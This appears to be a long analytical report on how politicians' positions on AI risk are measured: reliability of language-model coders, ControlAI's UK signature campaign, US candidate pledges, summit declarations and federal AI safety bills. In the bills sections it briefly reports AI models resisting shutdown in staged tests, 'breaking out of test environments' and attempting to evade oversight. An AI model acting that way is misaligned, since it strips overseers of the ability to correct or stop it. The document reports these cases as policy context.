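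Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that chance would produce. Each coder says "yes" 10 per cent of the time and "no" 90 per cent of the time. If they were choosing at random at those rates, they would both say yes in 1 per cent of cases (0.1 × 0.1) and both say no in 81 per cent (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree 82 per cent of the time. Kappa is the agreement achieved beyond chance, divided by the most that was possible:

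kappa = (0.90 - 0.82) / (1 - 0.82) = 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's alpha, a related statistic, works similarly. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024) follows the convention that an alpha above 0.8 is satisfactory and one below 0.67 is too low to support conclusions from the labels.

Chueri and Törnberg, for example, tested their scheme for coding parliamentary speeches by comparing a language model's decisions with those of the lead human coder. On whether a speech was about AI and work, kappa was 0.947. On a set of deliberately difficult speeches, raw agreement was high but kappa was only 0.679, because chance alone would have produced agreement on more than half of them. Deciding how seriously a politician takes AGI requires much more judgement than this fairly simple question, so kappa may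 well be lower.

NOTUS, Penta and the LessWrong author did not publish figures of this kind. Mathur, who sorted the members alone, called the method "inherently subjective". Asking members to check their own labels was a real test, and the other two projects did nothing similar. But politicians, unlike a second coder, have a stake in the answer.

High overall accuracy would not show that a language model codes statements reliably either. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026) advises researchers who use language models as coders to check the errors in each category separately, against a sample that people have labelled. On the AGI-pilled list, for example, Claude found quotations for about 380 members, and the author counted about 20 of them as AGI-pilled. A judge that never put anyone in that category would miss all of them but still match the author's verdict about 95 per cent of the time.

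### Errors that language models make as judges

The LessWrong author checked the quotations printed in *What Washington Says About AGI* against their sources and spot-checked some of GPT-4o's scores, which seemed reasonable. But in the comments, the author described the scoring as "pretty noisy" and agreed that a second pass to verify the results would be a good idea.

One problem is that models' scores cluster on certain numbers. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) had several models rate texts from 1 to 9. Llama 3.3 gave most of the campaign advertisements either a 1 or an 8 for negativity, while human comparisons of the same advertisements produced a smoother spread. On scales from 0 to 100, like the one for China, models tend to give multiples of 5 or 10.

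The LessWrong author used a known remedy, which is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each before it writes an answer, instead of taking the most likely one. If GPT-4o assigned a 60 per cent probability to "90" and 40 per cent to "30", the score would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 66 instead of 90. Licht and colleagues found that this brings scores closer to human judgements. It helps less when a model puts nearly all its probability on one number, as larger models often do. Licht and colleagues also found that different models, even from the same family, agreed at best moderately when they scored texts directly.

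A model may score a statement by its party rather than its content, which is a more serious problem for any comparison of the parties. Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They showed four models each statement in the same wording, once without a party's name and once under the name of each of four parties, and asked whether it was positive, negative or neutral about immigration. The models were 13.9 percentage points more likely to label a statement positive when it carried the Greens' name, and 17.2 points more likely to label it negative when it carried the name of the far-right Freedom Party.

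Human coders had shown the same bias in an earlier experiment with these statements, but only for the Greens and the Freedom Party. The models also showed it for the two centrist parties. GPT-4o, the judge in the LessWrong project, was one of the four models tested. Its alpha against the human coders averaged 0.55, below the threshold for usable labels, and fell to 0.37 for statements attributed to the Freedom Party.

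Hiding the speaker's party helps keep it from influencing the score. Chueri and Törnberg gave their model each speech without the party family, although the text can still reveal who is speaking. GPT-4o scored individual politicians, most of whom it would recognize by name. If it associated Democrats with worry about existential risk, it may have given their quotations higher scores for worry than similar ones from Republicans. That would exaggerate the party difference on risk. This bias is less likely to have affected the AGI-pilled score, since people don't associate awareness of AGI with either party.

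Other research suggests that the ranking of the members is more reliable than their scores. In *Knowing Which, Not How Much*, Attia and Chudziak (2026) tested seven models on eight parties in Japan and South Korea, and checked the answers against an existing hand-coded database of manifestos. The models correctly identified which of four parties put most emphasis on an issue 58.1 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for always naming the same party. They placed a single party correctly on a four-level scale of emphasis 22.4 per cent of the time, which is worse than the 37.9 per cent for always choosing the lowest level.

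Those models were working from memory. When Attia and Chudziak put the correct levels into the prompt, accuracy rose to 95.6 per cent, so the models could use the scale once they had the facts. GPT-4o's task fell in between, because the prompt included quotations but not the levels they implied. Ranking members is enough to assess the claim that Bill Foster, a former physicist who has spoken about deceptive AI, takes the risk more seriously than most colleagues, but the claim that about 20 members are AGI-pilled also requires deciding what level qualifies.

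*Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys* (2025) also supports using rankings. Language models compared pairs of US federal agencies and judged which was more liberal or conservative. The resulting ranking correlated strongly with ratings from an earlier expert survey. It placed the Environmental Protection Agency near the liberal end and the immigration enforcement agency near the conservative end. However, people have written about the politics of those agencies for decades, so the method may work less well for a junior representative who has made only two remarks about AI.

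Errors in individual scores matter more because they often don't cancel out across a whole party. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 coding tasks from published social science with 18 language models and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even the best models led to the wrong conclusion for about 31 per cent of the hypotheses. For tasks that classified ideology or the framing of an issue, the risk of a wrong conclusion exceeded 65 per cent with some combinations of model and instructions.

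The most common error was missing a real difference. The LessWrong finding that AGI awareness has no party split could be an error of this kind, because noisy scores can hide a real difference. The finding also comes from looking at a plot, without a statistical test, and the list of names behind it is short. If better evidence removed three Republicans from the list and added three Democrats, the count would change from ten each to thirteen Democrats and seven Republicans.

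The plots can mislead in the other direction too. The author thought moderates might be less worried about existential risk than members at either extreme, because the dots seemed to form a U. A commenter pointed out that Congress has few moderates, so the middle would look empty anyway. Suppose there were 240 members on each wing and 40 in the centre, and 5 per cent of each group were very worried. The plot would show twelve very worried members on each wing and two in the centre, even though moderates were just as likely to be very worried. The author accepted this explanation as reasonable but still suspected the pattern was real.

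A modest amount of human labelling would reduce these risks. Baumann and colleagues found that analysing only 100 human labels, without model labels, held false positives to around 10 per cent, compared with 30 to 40 per cent for uncorrected mixtures of human and model labels. Such a small sample misses many real differences, but a person could label every member of Congress, as Mathur did for 256 of them without assistance.

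### Old quotations and softened labels

A score combines a politician's statements from different years as if they were all made on the same day. Crenshaw's place on the AGI-pilled list is based on a 2023 podcast appearance with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, and the list's author flagged its age. Even a recent podcast appearance with someone is weak evidence of agreement. Quotations can also go out of date quickly. A coder who relied on Ted Lieu's remarks from 2024 would record him as worried but without a policy, and would miss the shutdown bill of 2026.

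All three projects also predate the burst of comments that followed Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026. A fair comparison of members would use statements from the same period, or at least give the date of each member's latest statement beside their score.

A politician's staff can also change a label. At a roundtable in 2026, Representative Dave Min, a California Democrat, said that if politicians did not prepare for the challenges AI creates, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". Mathur labelled him critical. After Mathur's email, Min sent NOTUS a statement that called AI's innovation "exciting in so many ways" and mentioned safety concerns and the effect on workers. Mathur then moved him to the mixed category.

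The new label may well be more accurate. Min's remark at the roundtable was a warning about being unprepared, and someone excited about AI could sincerely make it. But Min's office issued its statement just after learning how a news outlet planned to describe Min. A single label can't show that the remark and the statement were prompted by different things.

The pattern of objections suggests that concern about image played some part. Mathur's first version labeled a dozen more Democrats critical, and their communications staff complained that the word oversimplified their views. Only one Democrat with a positive label objected. The one Republican office that asked for a change wanted to move from mixed to positive. If the original labels had contained only random mistakes, offices in each party should have asked for changes in both directions. Mathur's rule may also have made it too easy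 for Democrats to be labeled critical, since sponsoring one bill for safeguards could be enough.

These changes, which followed one round of emails, lowered the share of critical Democrats by about nine points. Nearly 60 per cent of 134 Democrats is about 80 people, and adding back the dozen gives 92, or 69 per cent. Most offices never replied, and their members' labels stayed the same. Two members with identical records could therefore have ended up in different categories because only one member's office replied.

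### What the unlabelled members could change

Mathur's percentages describe the members who had said enough to label, and those members may not be typical, because politicians with strong views on AI have more reason to talk about it. Worst-case bounds can show how far a percentage could move if the members without labels were as different as possible from those in the data.

The 2024 elections gave Democrats 260 seats across the two chambers and Republicans 273, and later vacancies and party switches make little difference to the calculation. Mathur labelled 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans, leaving 126 Democrats and 155 Republicans unlabelled. NOTUS gives only approximate shares, so the table uses the largest whole number of members that fits each one, which is 80 for critical Democrats. The share for the whole party therefore ranges from 31 per cent (80 out of 260), if none of the 126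 unlabelled Democrats is critical, to 79 per cent (206 out of 260), if all of them are.

| Group | Share of labelled members | Lowest possible share of the party | Highest possible share of the party |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats, critical | 60% (80 of 134) | 31% | 79% |
| Democrats, positive | 15% (20 of 134) | 8% | 56% |
| Republicans, positive | 69% (82 of 118) | 30% | 87% |
| Republicans, critical | 14% (17 of 118) | 6% | 63% |

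These ranges are wide enough that the true figures could show a reversal. At one extreme, 56 per cent of Democrats and only 30 per cent of Republicans would be positive about AI. The bounds also treat every existing label as correct, so they don't account for the coding errors described above.

The extremes are very unlikely, though. Even if only 20 per cent of the unlabelled Republicans were positive, about 70 per cent of the unlabelled Democrats would have to be positive for the two parties to be equal. Nothing in the public record suggests that quiet members differ so sharply from the colleagues who speak for their parties. It is therefore fairly safe to conclude which party is more positive, but not by how much.

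The lowest figures in the table apply if members who have said little about AI have no firm view of it, which is also a realistic possibility. In that case, about 31 per cent of Democrats are critical, about 30 per cent of Republicans are positive, and the largest group in each party is uncommitted or mixed. The parties would still lean in opposite directions, but "Democrats are critical of AI" would be true of fewer than a third of Democrats.

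The same calculation can be applied to *What Washington Says About AGI*, but its meaning depends on what is being measured. In a count of members who have publicly taken AGI seriously, those without quotations simply don't qualify, so the result is 21 out of 535, or about 4 per cent. For private views, the 151 members without quotations are missing data, and the figure would be 32 per cent if all of them were privately convinced.

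The two projects also differ on how many members have said enough to assess. Claude found substantial quotations for about 380 members in January, and five months later Mathur found enough material for 256. Members can't have withdrawn their earlier remarks, so either Claude accepted thinner evidence or Mathur missed some remarks.

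## Signed statements, pledges and candidate questionnaires

Researchers who score politicians' remarks learn little about a politician who has said almost nothing. Campaigners get around this by asking many politicians to respond to the same statement, pledge or questionnaire. The responses are easier to compare than quotations from different occasions. However, an organisation with a cause writes the text and chooses whom to ask, so the list of names also depends on how hard that organisation works.

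### What ControlAI's supporters signed

Since late 2024 ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, has been asking members of Britain's legislatures to sign its four-sentence *Campaign Statement*. A member can sign it without believing that AI poses a risk of extinction. The first sentence says that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called that risk a global priority. The second praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth and public services. The third, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security", is the only direct claim about danger, and it does not mention extinction. The last calls on the UK to deliver on its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign just to hold the government to its programme.

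Others describe the signatures in stronger terms. In an Effective Altruism Forum post evaluating the campaign, lgonza and a co-author write that the statement recognises superintelligence as an extinction risk, although its text never directly links the two. ControlAI itself wants a worldwide ban, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* that slowing development would do nothing about the threat. Politicians who signed the statement have not endorsed that view.

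The signatories also have different interests. Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign in the House of Lords, told the journalist Kamal Ahmed that success would mean guardrails and formal recognition of the threat, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI industry (Ahmed, 2026, *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*). Anneliese Dodds, another signatory, complained in the Commons about the AI Security Institute in relation to sexualised images.

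By 5 May 2026 ControlAI reported 125 signatories, 93 of them at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Its website that month listed 120 different people (the MP Kim Johnson appeared twice): 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 devolved members. The other five may have signed too recently to appear, or preferred not to be listed. At the end of July Ahmed still gave the total as "more than 125".

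ControlAI correctly calls its support cross-party, but the parties are unevenly represented among the MPs. Of the 44 MPs on the website, 25 won their seats for Labour and only three for the Conservatives. All four MPs whom Plaid Cymru elected in 2024 signed, as did all four Greens. Members of small parties risk little by asking the government for something it has delayed. The peers include more Conservatives, among them Viscount Camrose, a former AI minister.

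### From first contact to signature

ControlAI began with no contacts in Parliament. Its staff approach members without an introduction, offer a briefing on extinction risk and ask those they meet to sign. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly and to act in Parliament, for example through a debate or an amendment. About three full-time advisers do this work in the UK.

ControlAI held more than 160 meetings. About 48.5 per cent of the politicians who did not support its campaign beforehand signed. If that rate applied to all 160 meetings, they produced about 78 of the roughly 125 signatures, and the other 47 or so came from people who signed by email or before the briefing began. Emails that ControlAI helps constituents send account for an estimated five to ten signatures.

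The rate of nearly one in two covers only members who agreed to a meeting, and any who ignored an invitation were probably less interested to begin with. It therefore doesn't show that half of Parliament would sign if someone explained the issue. If ControlAI had approached 1,000 members, met 160 and collected 78 signatures, for example, 49 per cent of those it met would have signed, but only 8 per cent of those it approached.

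The rate also doesn't measure how many members the briefings persuaded. Some may have already been worried and signed at the first opportunity, while others may have signed because it felt awkward to refuse a polite visitor. ControlAI could test this by briefing a random half of the members who accept a meeting, then asking both halves the same questions before briefing the rest.

The campaign also affects other records of politicians' views. Two signatories, Berger and Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, asked about superintelligence in the Lords in early 2026, so a researcher should not treat signatures and speeches as independent signs of growing concern.

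### The comparison with eight other campaigns

lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concluded that it was at or near the top for speed of recruitment. They also judged that further money for its work with lawmakers would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce the risk of extinction from superintelligence. They declare a conflict of interest. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and counts some of its staff as founders and members, and ControlAI was able to comment on the draft.

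The campaigns differ in almost every respect that matters for the comparison.

| Campaign | Supporters | Time | What supporters did |
|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 parliamentarians | 16 months | Signed the statement |
| Zero Hour | 192 MPs and 54 peers | About 5.5 years | Backed a climate and nature bill |
| People's Pledge | 87 MPs | About 12 months | Backed a referendum on the EU |
| Conservative Environment Network | Over 130 MPs at its peak | 15 years | Affiliated with broad principles |
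| Net Zero Scrutiny Group | About 50 | About 3 years | Signed open letters against net zero policies |
| Palestine Solidarity Campaign | 1,152 councillors | About 2 months | Signed a pledge through an online form |
| Greenpeace | 223,737 voters | About 12 months | Pledged to vote with the climate in mind |
| Results UK | Over 375 parliamentarians | 40 years | Joined all-party groups |
| Friends of the Earth's Big Ask | 412 MPs | 3.5 years | Signed a motion for a climate law |

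The Greenpeace and Palestine campaign examples involve voters and councillors respectively, so they are weak evidence of how quickly parliamentarians sign statements or pledges. Joining an all-party group on a subject shows much less commitment than endorsing a policy on it.

Zero Hour is the closest match to ControlAI, since it was also a small organisation that asked members to back a specific position. ControlAI gained about 94 supporters a year and Zero Hour about 45, but both gained about 35 MPs a year. Zero Hour signed up 192 MPs over five and a half years. ControlAI's Westminster signatories split almost equally between the two houses, so about 46 were MPs. ControlAI's lead therefore comes from peers, who do not face voters, and devolved members, who cannot pass the UK-wide regulation requested in the statement.

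The two campaigns also look similar when measured by staff time. ControlAI had three advisers working for 16 months, or four years of staff time in total, so it gained about 31 signatures per year of staff time. Zero Hour had one or two people on parliamentary work, so it gained between 22 and 45, but it also had 75,523 registered supporters who could press their own MPs.

The Big Ask gained MPs' support faster than ControlAI, at about 118 MPs a year. lgonza and the co-author discount this because MPs risk little by signing an early day motion, a formal proposal that the Commons rarely debates. Yet in their table they rate the Big Ask's request as moderate to high in difficulty, and ControlAI's as high. The result depends heavily on these ratings, which were assigned by people close to ControlAI.

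Their figure of 8.9 per cent for the share of all parliamentarians ControlAI reached, which they compare with the Palestine campaign's 6.8 per cent of councillors, also looks too high. The Commons has 650 members, the Lords roughly 800 and the three devolved legislatures had 279 before the May 2026 elections, so 125 signatories is closer to 7 per cent.

One good argument for ControlAI is that its subject was new. When it started, according to the evaluation, Ted Lieu was the only sitting legislator anywhere who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI. By contrast, Zero Hour launched after Parliament had adopted a net zero target, and the People's Pledge began with 61 per cent public support for a referendum and gained Boris Johnson's signature within ten days. But campaigns tend to collect the easiest names first, so comparing ControlAI's first 16 months with more than five years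 of Zero Hour favours ControlAI. It would be fairer to compare the first 16 months of each. The evaluation shows that a small team gathered signatures quickly on an unfamiliar issue, but not that it was more efficient than comparable campaigns.

### A demand for a ban

In September 2026 some British lawmakers went much further than the statement. More than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asking him to back a ban on superintelligence, and the government replied that this was not the right approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026). The lawmakers also wanted an international agreement to prevent the creation of superintelligence (The Jakarta Post, *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security*, 2026). The ban would come through a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced (Mondaq, *Will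 The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026).

Only MPs and peers signed the letter, so it should be compared with the earlier statement's 93 Westminster signatories, not all 125. The letter demanded a ban, yet it attracted at least three-quarters as many names as the statement's much milder request for regulation. The mild wording was therefore probably not why most people signed the statement. However, the letter became public a week after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, and some of its signers might have refused to sign it in May.

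### Traffic lights and questionnaires in US elections

American groups have more often asked candidates to state their own position than to sign a statement, and have then published a grade. The Center for AI Policy's *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024), one of the first such attempts, graded only whether candidates had a position. It covered the presidential and vice-presidential nominees and 26 Senate candidates in 13 states. In late August 2024 the advocacy group checked their campaign websites and gave each candidate a red, yellow or green light. It wrote that it did not approve or disapprove of any candidate's position.

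The Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* for the 2026 midterm elections uses the same three colours differently. It gives voters five questions to ask a candidate and describes what good and bad answers sound like.

| Colour | Center for AI Policy, 2024 | Center for Humane Technology, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The website has at least one specific proposal on AI | The candidate understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first |
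| Yellow | The website mentions AI but proposes nothing specific | The candidate is broadly aware of the problem but may lack solutions |
| Red | The website does not mention AI | The candidate dismisses the problem and may favour the industry's arguments |

A candidate whose website gave a detailed plan to repeal every rule on AI would get a green light from the first group and a red one from the second. A candidate who had expressed a fear of human extinction only in interviews would have received a red light in 2024. An advantage of the older method is that two people checking the same website would nearly always agree. Voters using the newer one have to decide for themselves whether a candidate "understands" the problem.

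Neither scheme measures views on alignment. The Center for Humane Technology raises five problems: the lack of a local voice in decisions, weak regulation, job losses, companies' avoidance of liability, and harm to children from chatbots. It also publishes a companion guide that advises campaigns on how to talk about these issues. A candidate who has read it should do well on the voters' questions, whatever they believed beforehand. The group refers voters to another website, ontheballot.ai, for the positions of congressional candidates.

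In 2026, Public First Action, an advocacy group backed by Anthropic, sent a questionnaire to candidates for the House, the Senate, governor and state attorney general. Axios' *Super PACs hunt for the ideal AI candidate* lists the topics as transparency, children, the workforce, national security, whistleblower protection and the balance between federal and state power. Several of these bear on alignment, since whistleblowers and disclosure rules can reveal dangerous behaviour that a company would rather hide. The group has ties to three super PACs that can spend for or against candidates, so candidates have a reason to give the answers they think the group wants.

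Gold (2026) reports in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates* that Guardrails Action warned politicians in October 2026 that they would face "active, mobilized opposition" unless they committed to safety regulation. A promise made under such a threat is poor evidence of private belief, but it may still be useful to voters, who can hold the candidate to it later.

### The AI Pact and the problem of bundled demands

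By August 2026 more than 15 candidates had signed the AI Pact, a set of five promises. (The European Commission has an unrelated scheme for companies with the same name.) Signers promise, among other things, to advocate mandatory safety reviews for AI models, to support a dividend sharing AI's profits with workers, and to make sure people and companies can sue over harm from AI. They also promise to support bans on tax breaks, secret deals and excessive energy use for data centres. The pact grew out of a campaign against money in politics and is funded by a progressive political action committee.

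All the signers were Democrats except Dan Osborn, an independent running for the Senate in Nebraska. Daniel Lobo-Lewis, one of the founders, said that Republicans would be welcome and that the wording was deliberately moderate, a "floor" that candidates with close ties to labour unions could accept. For example, the pact does not demand a halt to data centre construction, because several unions support the building work.

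Of the promises described above, the safety reviews come closest to alignment, but a signature does not show whether that promise mattered to the signer. Gina Hinojosa, a Texas candidate for governor who signed, spoke mainly about jobs, health and the replacement of teachers and nurses. Justin Pearson, a Tennessee legislator who also signed, became nationally known for opposing pollution from data centres. Either could also care about misaligned AI.

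Bundling makes a missing signature just as ambiguous. A Republican who wanted strict safety reviews but disliked the workers' dividend would be missing from the list. If 80 per cent of candidates supported each of the five promises, and support for each was independent of support for the others, only about a third would support all five (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). In reality, people who favour one of these policies are more likely to favour the others, so the share would be higher, but it could never exceed support for the least popular promise.

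In Nebraska, two groups credited opposing candidates with sound views on AI. Osborn signed the pact. A super PAC tied to Public First Action ran ads supporting his opponent, the Republican senator Pete Ricketts, because Ricketts wanted to keep advanced chips from foreign adversaries. A Nebraska voter worried about losing control of AI would have learned little from either fact.

In the United States, ControlAI asks lawmakers only for a global prohibition on superintelligence and refuses to support measures that do not address the risk of extinction, such as data centre moratoriums. A signature on that single demand would be easier to interpret than one on the pact, which bundles several demands, but fewer politicians might be willing to sign.

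Politicians reveal more about their views when they write the text themselves. State legislators Scott Wiener, Alex Bores and Daniel Didech and two colleagues wrote to leading AI companies asking them to negotiate a shared limit on the pace of development, with outside parties checking compliance. According to Wiener's office, the signers had written the country's first AI safety laws. Only five people signed the letter, but it makes clear which policy they wanted.

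### What a missing name shows

ControlAI has probably never briefed most of the British legislators who have not signed its statement. It says that it has briefed over 150 parliamentarians, out of some 1,700 across the UK's legislatures. It would be more useful to know who declined to sign after a briefing, but the public list names only supporters. By convention, sitting ministers must publicly support government policy, so their absence from the list is not evidence of their views.

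A refusal to answer is more informative when journalists ask everyone in a group the same question. In August 2026 Axios asked nearly 20 possible Democratic presidential candidates whether they supported Bernie Sanders's call for AI companies to "stop building machines that humans cannot control". About half, including Kamala Harris and Gavin Newsom, did not respond, and only one answered directly, according to Axios's *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026).

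The rest were not necessarily opponents, since almost nobody criticised Sanders either. Many of those who replied talked about data centres instead. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's chief of staff pointed to her bill for a moratorium on building them and declined to comment on halting the technology. The offices of Chris Van Hollen and Cory Booker cited a bill on energy costs.

Later events suggest that some of these politicians were avoiding the question rather than lacking a view on AI risk. Mark Kelly's spokesperson told Axios only that communities should be able to refuse data centres, yet Kelly was among the Democrats who responded publicly to Coxon's warning a few weeks later. Van Hollen later called for urgent talks with China on guardrails and testing. Adam Carlson, a progressive pollster, suggested to Axios that the likely candidates were waiting for the November elections before taking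 clearer positions. The survey is therefore decent evidence that in August these Democrats saw more risk than reward in taking a side on a pause, but weak evidence of what they believed about the danger.

### Declarations signed by governments

Governments also sign texts that others have drafted, such as the three declarations below from international summits on AI. Officials negotiate the wording beforehand, so a country's signature reflects diplomacy as well as its leader's opinion.

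| Summit | Who signed | Who declined | Treatment of safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US, the UK and China | No major participant | Warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and of problems in controlling advanced AI |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and international bodies, including China, India and the EU | The US and the UK | Praised earlier safety work, but gave more space to access, jobs and sustainability |
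| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and international bodies, including the US, the UK and China | No leading AI power | Emphasised secure and trustworthy AI and voluntary action by industry |

The Bletchley Declaration is the most relevant to alignment, because it named unintended problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent" as a source of substantial risk. The two later texts discussed catastrophe less and had more signatories, partly because the hosts chose to involve more countries. A weaker text is also easier to sign, so the increase in signatories is not evidence that governments were becoming more concerned about losing control of AI.

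A list of signatories doesn't show why a country refused to sign. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, but for different reasons. The United States refused mainly because it feared too much regulation. Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation at the summit and said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety. The British government said the text did too little, because it lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal sufficiently with national security.

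A president's signature can be just as hard to interpret. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-page accord at the White House. The companies agreed to independent audits and to protections against unintended access to computer systems, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). An Israeli report on the text, ynet's *בכירי חברות ה-AI חתמו על הסכם עם טראמפ*, adds that the companies must monitor how well their models conform to the goals and principles set for them, which is almost exactly what "alignment" means.

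Trump's "hoax" remark earlier that month was about AI destroying the world, so it doesn't conflict with the accord. But signing the accord committed Trump and the companies to very little. It states no penalty for a company that ignores it, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out, and Trump described it only as "morally binding".

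## Bills, cosponsors and votes as evidence of position

A bill is better evidence of a legislator's policy position than a remark about the dangers of AI, because the sponsor has to settle details that a speech can leave vague, such as which companies the rules cover, which agency enforces them and what happens to companies that break them. In 2026 members of Congress introduced many AI bills, but only a few concerned alignment, and Congress held almost no votes that show any member's view of it.

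### What bill trackers record

American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, publishes the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker*, a table of pending bills. The table lists each bill's sponsor, chamber, committee and number of cosponsors, and whether the other chamber has a matching bill. In early July 2026, the first dozen bills in the table had between one and four cosponsors each, in a Congress of 535 members.

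The tracker also sorts bills into five categories by purpose, but none of its labels is specific to alignment. The "Mitigating Harms" category includes bills on parental controls for chatbots, notices about copyrighted training data and reports on layoffs caused by AI.

The law firm Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists each bill's lead sponsor and status, but not its number of cosponsors. Steptoe describes the tracker as a selection of bills. On 3 August it had 37 under "Restrictions on Developers and Deployers". The table sorts these 37 by their lead sponsors' party and chamber, whereas Hung and colleagues sorted federal documents by the risks they address. It counts Bernie Sanders, an independent, with the Democrats.

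| Where members introduced the bill | Republican lead sponsors only | Democratic lead sponsors only | Both parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| House only | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Senate only | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Both chambers | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 10 | 12 |

Republicans led more of these bills than Democrats did, contrary to what the party labels from NOTUS or Penta would suggest. But some of the Republican bills have opposite aims. Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed shielding some AI developers from lawsuits. Representative Nathaniel Moran proposed requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour by their models, including attempts to evade human oversight or resist shutdown, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. Several other Republican bills concern trade with China.

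Only about four of the 37 bills deal mainly with the dangers of the most advanced models. Three had lead sponsors from both parties, and the fourth is Moran's reporting bill. The bills closest to alignment were therefore unusually bipartisan at that point, although four is a small number and Steptoe chose which bills to list.

Inconsistent sponsor lists and shared short titles make it harder to score politicians using a tracker. Steptoe names two sponsors for the FRONTIER Act, a bill on oversight of advanced models, while Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, list six. Senator Mark Warner's "SAFE AI Act" would stop federal agencies from using certain AI models and is unrelated to the House proposal of the same name described below.

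Trackers also miss bills that nobody has introduced. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) reports that Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune were negotiating an AI safety bill in September, and that people close to the talks considered it the only realistic chance of legislation before the elections. Those talks mattered more than most of the bills that trackers list, but they would not have counted toward any of the three senators' tallies.

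### What supporters of six proposals commit to

The six proposals below are listed roughly from most to least demanding. The order is a matter of judgement, since a licence and a shutdown order restrict companies in different ways.

| Proposal | Named backers at launch | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders (I), Casar (D) | Ban superintelligence for good and pause advanced development until a new agency sets rules | Announced 3 September, not passed |
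| SAFE AI Act | Jacobs (D), Beyer (D), Maloy (R) | Set binding safety standards and put government evaluators inside companies | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff (D) | Require federal approval before an advanced model's release | Introduced 3 December |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Obernolte, Houchin, Franklin (R); Trahan, Peters, Subramanyam (D) | Require published safety frameworks and outside audits, with emergency suspension | In committee, while Trahan promotes a revised version |
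| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu (D), Moran (R) | Make companies able to shut systems down, and let the government order it | In committee |
| Secure AI Development Act | Warner (D) | Set up testing before deployment and voluntary incident reports | Introduced 21 July |

The table lists fifteen people (nine Democrats, five Republicans and Sanders), less than 3 per cent of Congress. The FRONTIER Act started with five formal cosponsors, the Kill Switch Act with one and Warner's bill with none. Each of the fifteen backed only one of the six bills at launch, so a scorecard that counted bills would give Sanders and Warner the same score.

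Their bills differ widely. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, proposes up to 20 years in prison for people who violate the ban or the pause, and a "corporate death penalty" for companies. The new agency would oversee the destruction of any superintelligence that had been built. The ban would also cover systems with dangerous abilities such as "subverting shutdown commands". Some existing models have resisted shutdown in staged tests, so the ban, read strictly, might cover systems far short of superintelligence. Warner's bill, by contrast, would leave safety incident reporting voluntary.

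Of the proposals, the SAFE AI Act deals most directly with the speed of development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require set levels of human oversight. The oversight power would in effect allow it to ban fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given the pace of progress. A supporter who expects dangerous systems within a year would therefore be backing rules that mostly take effect too late.

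Its three sponsors gave different reasons for supporting it. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments". Celeste Maloy, the Republican, said that companies should show they had "done their homework", and welcomed clear rules, outside checks and room for Utah to set its own safeguards. Her statement does not mention AI escaping control. A coder can infer from Maloy's sponsorship that she wants government checks on advanced AI, but not that she shares Jacobs's fears.

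A strict bill may also have little to do with alignment. The American AI Security Act, from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to powerful models before release. This is stricter than Warner's voluntary reports, but like Klobuchar's testing proposal, it targets misuse. The reviews would check whether models could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

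### The details of the Kill Switch Act

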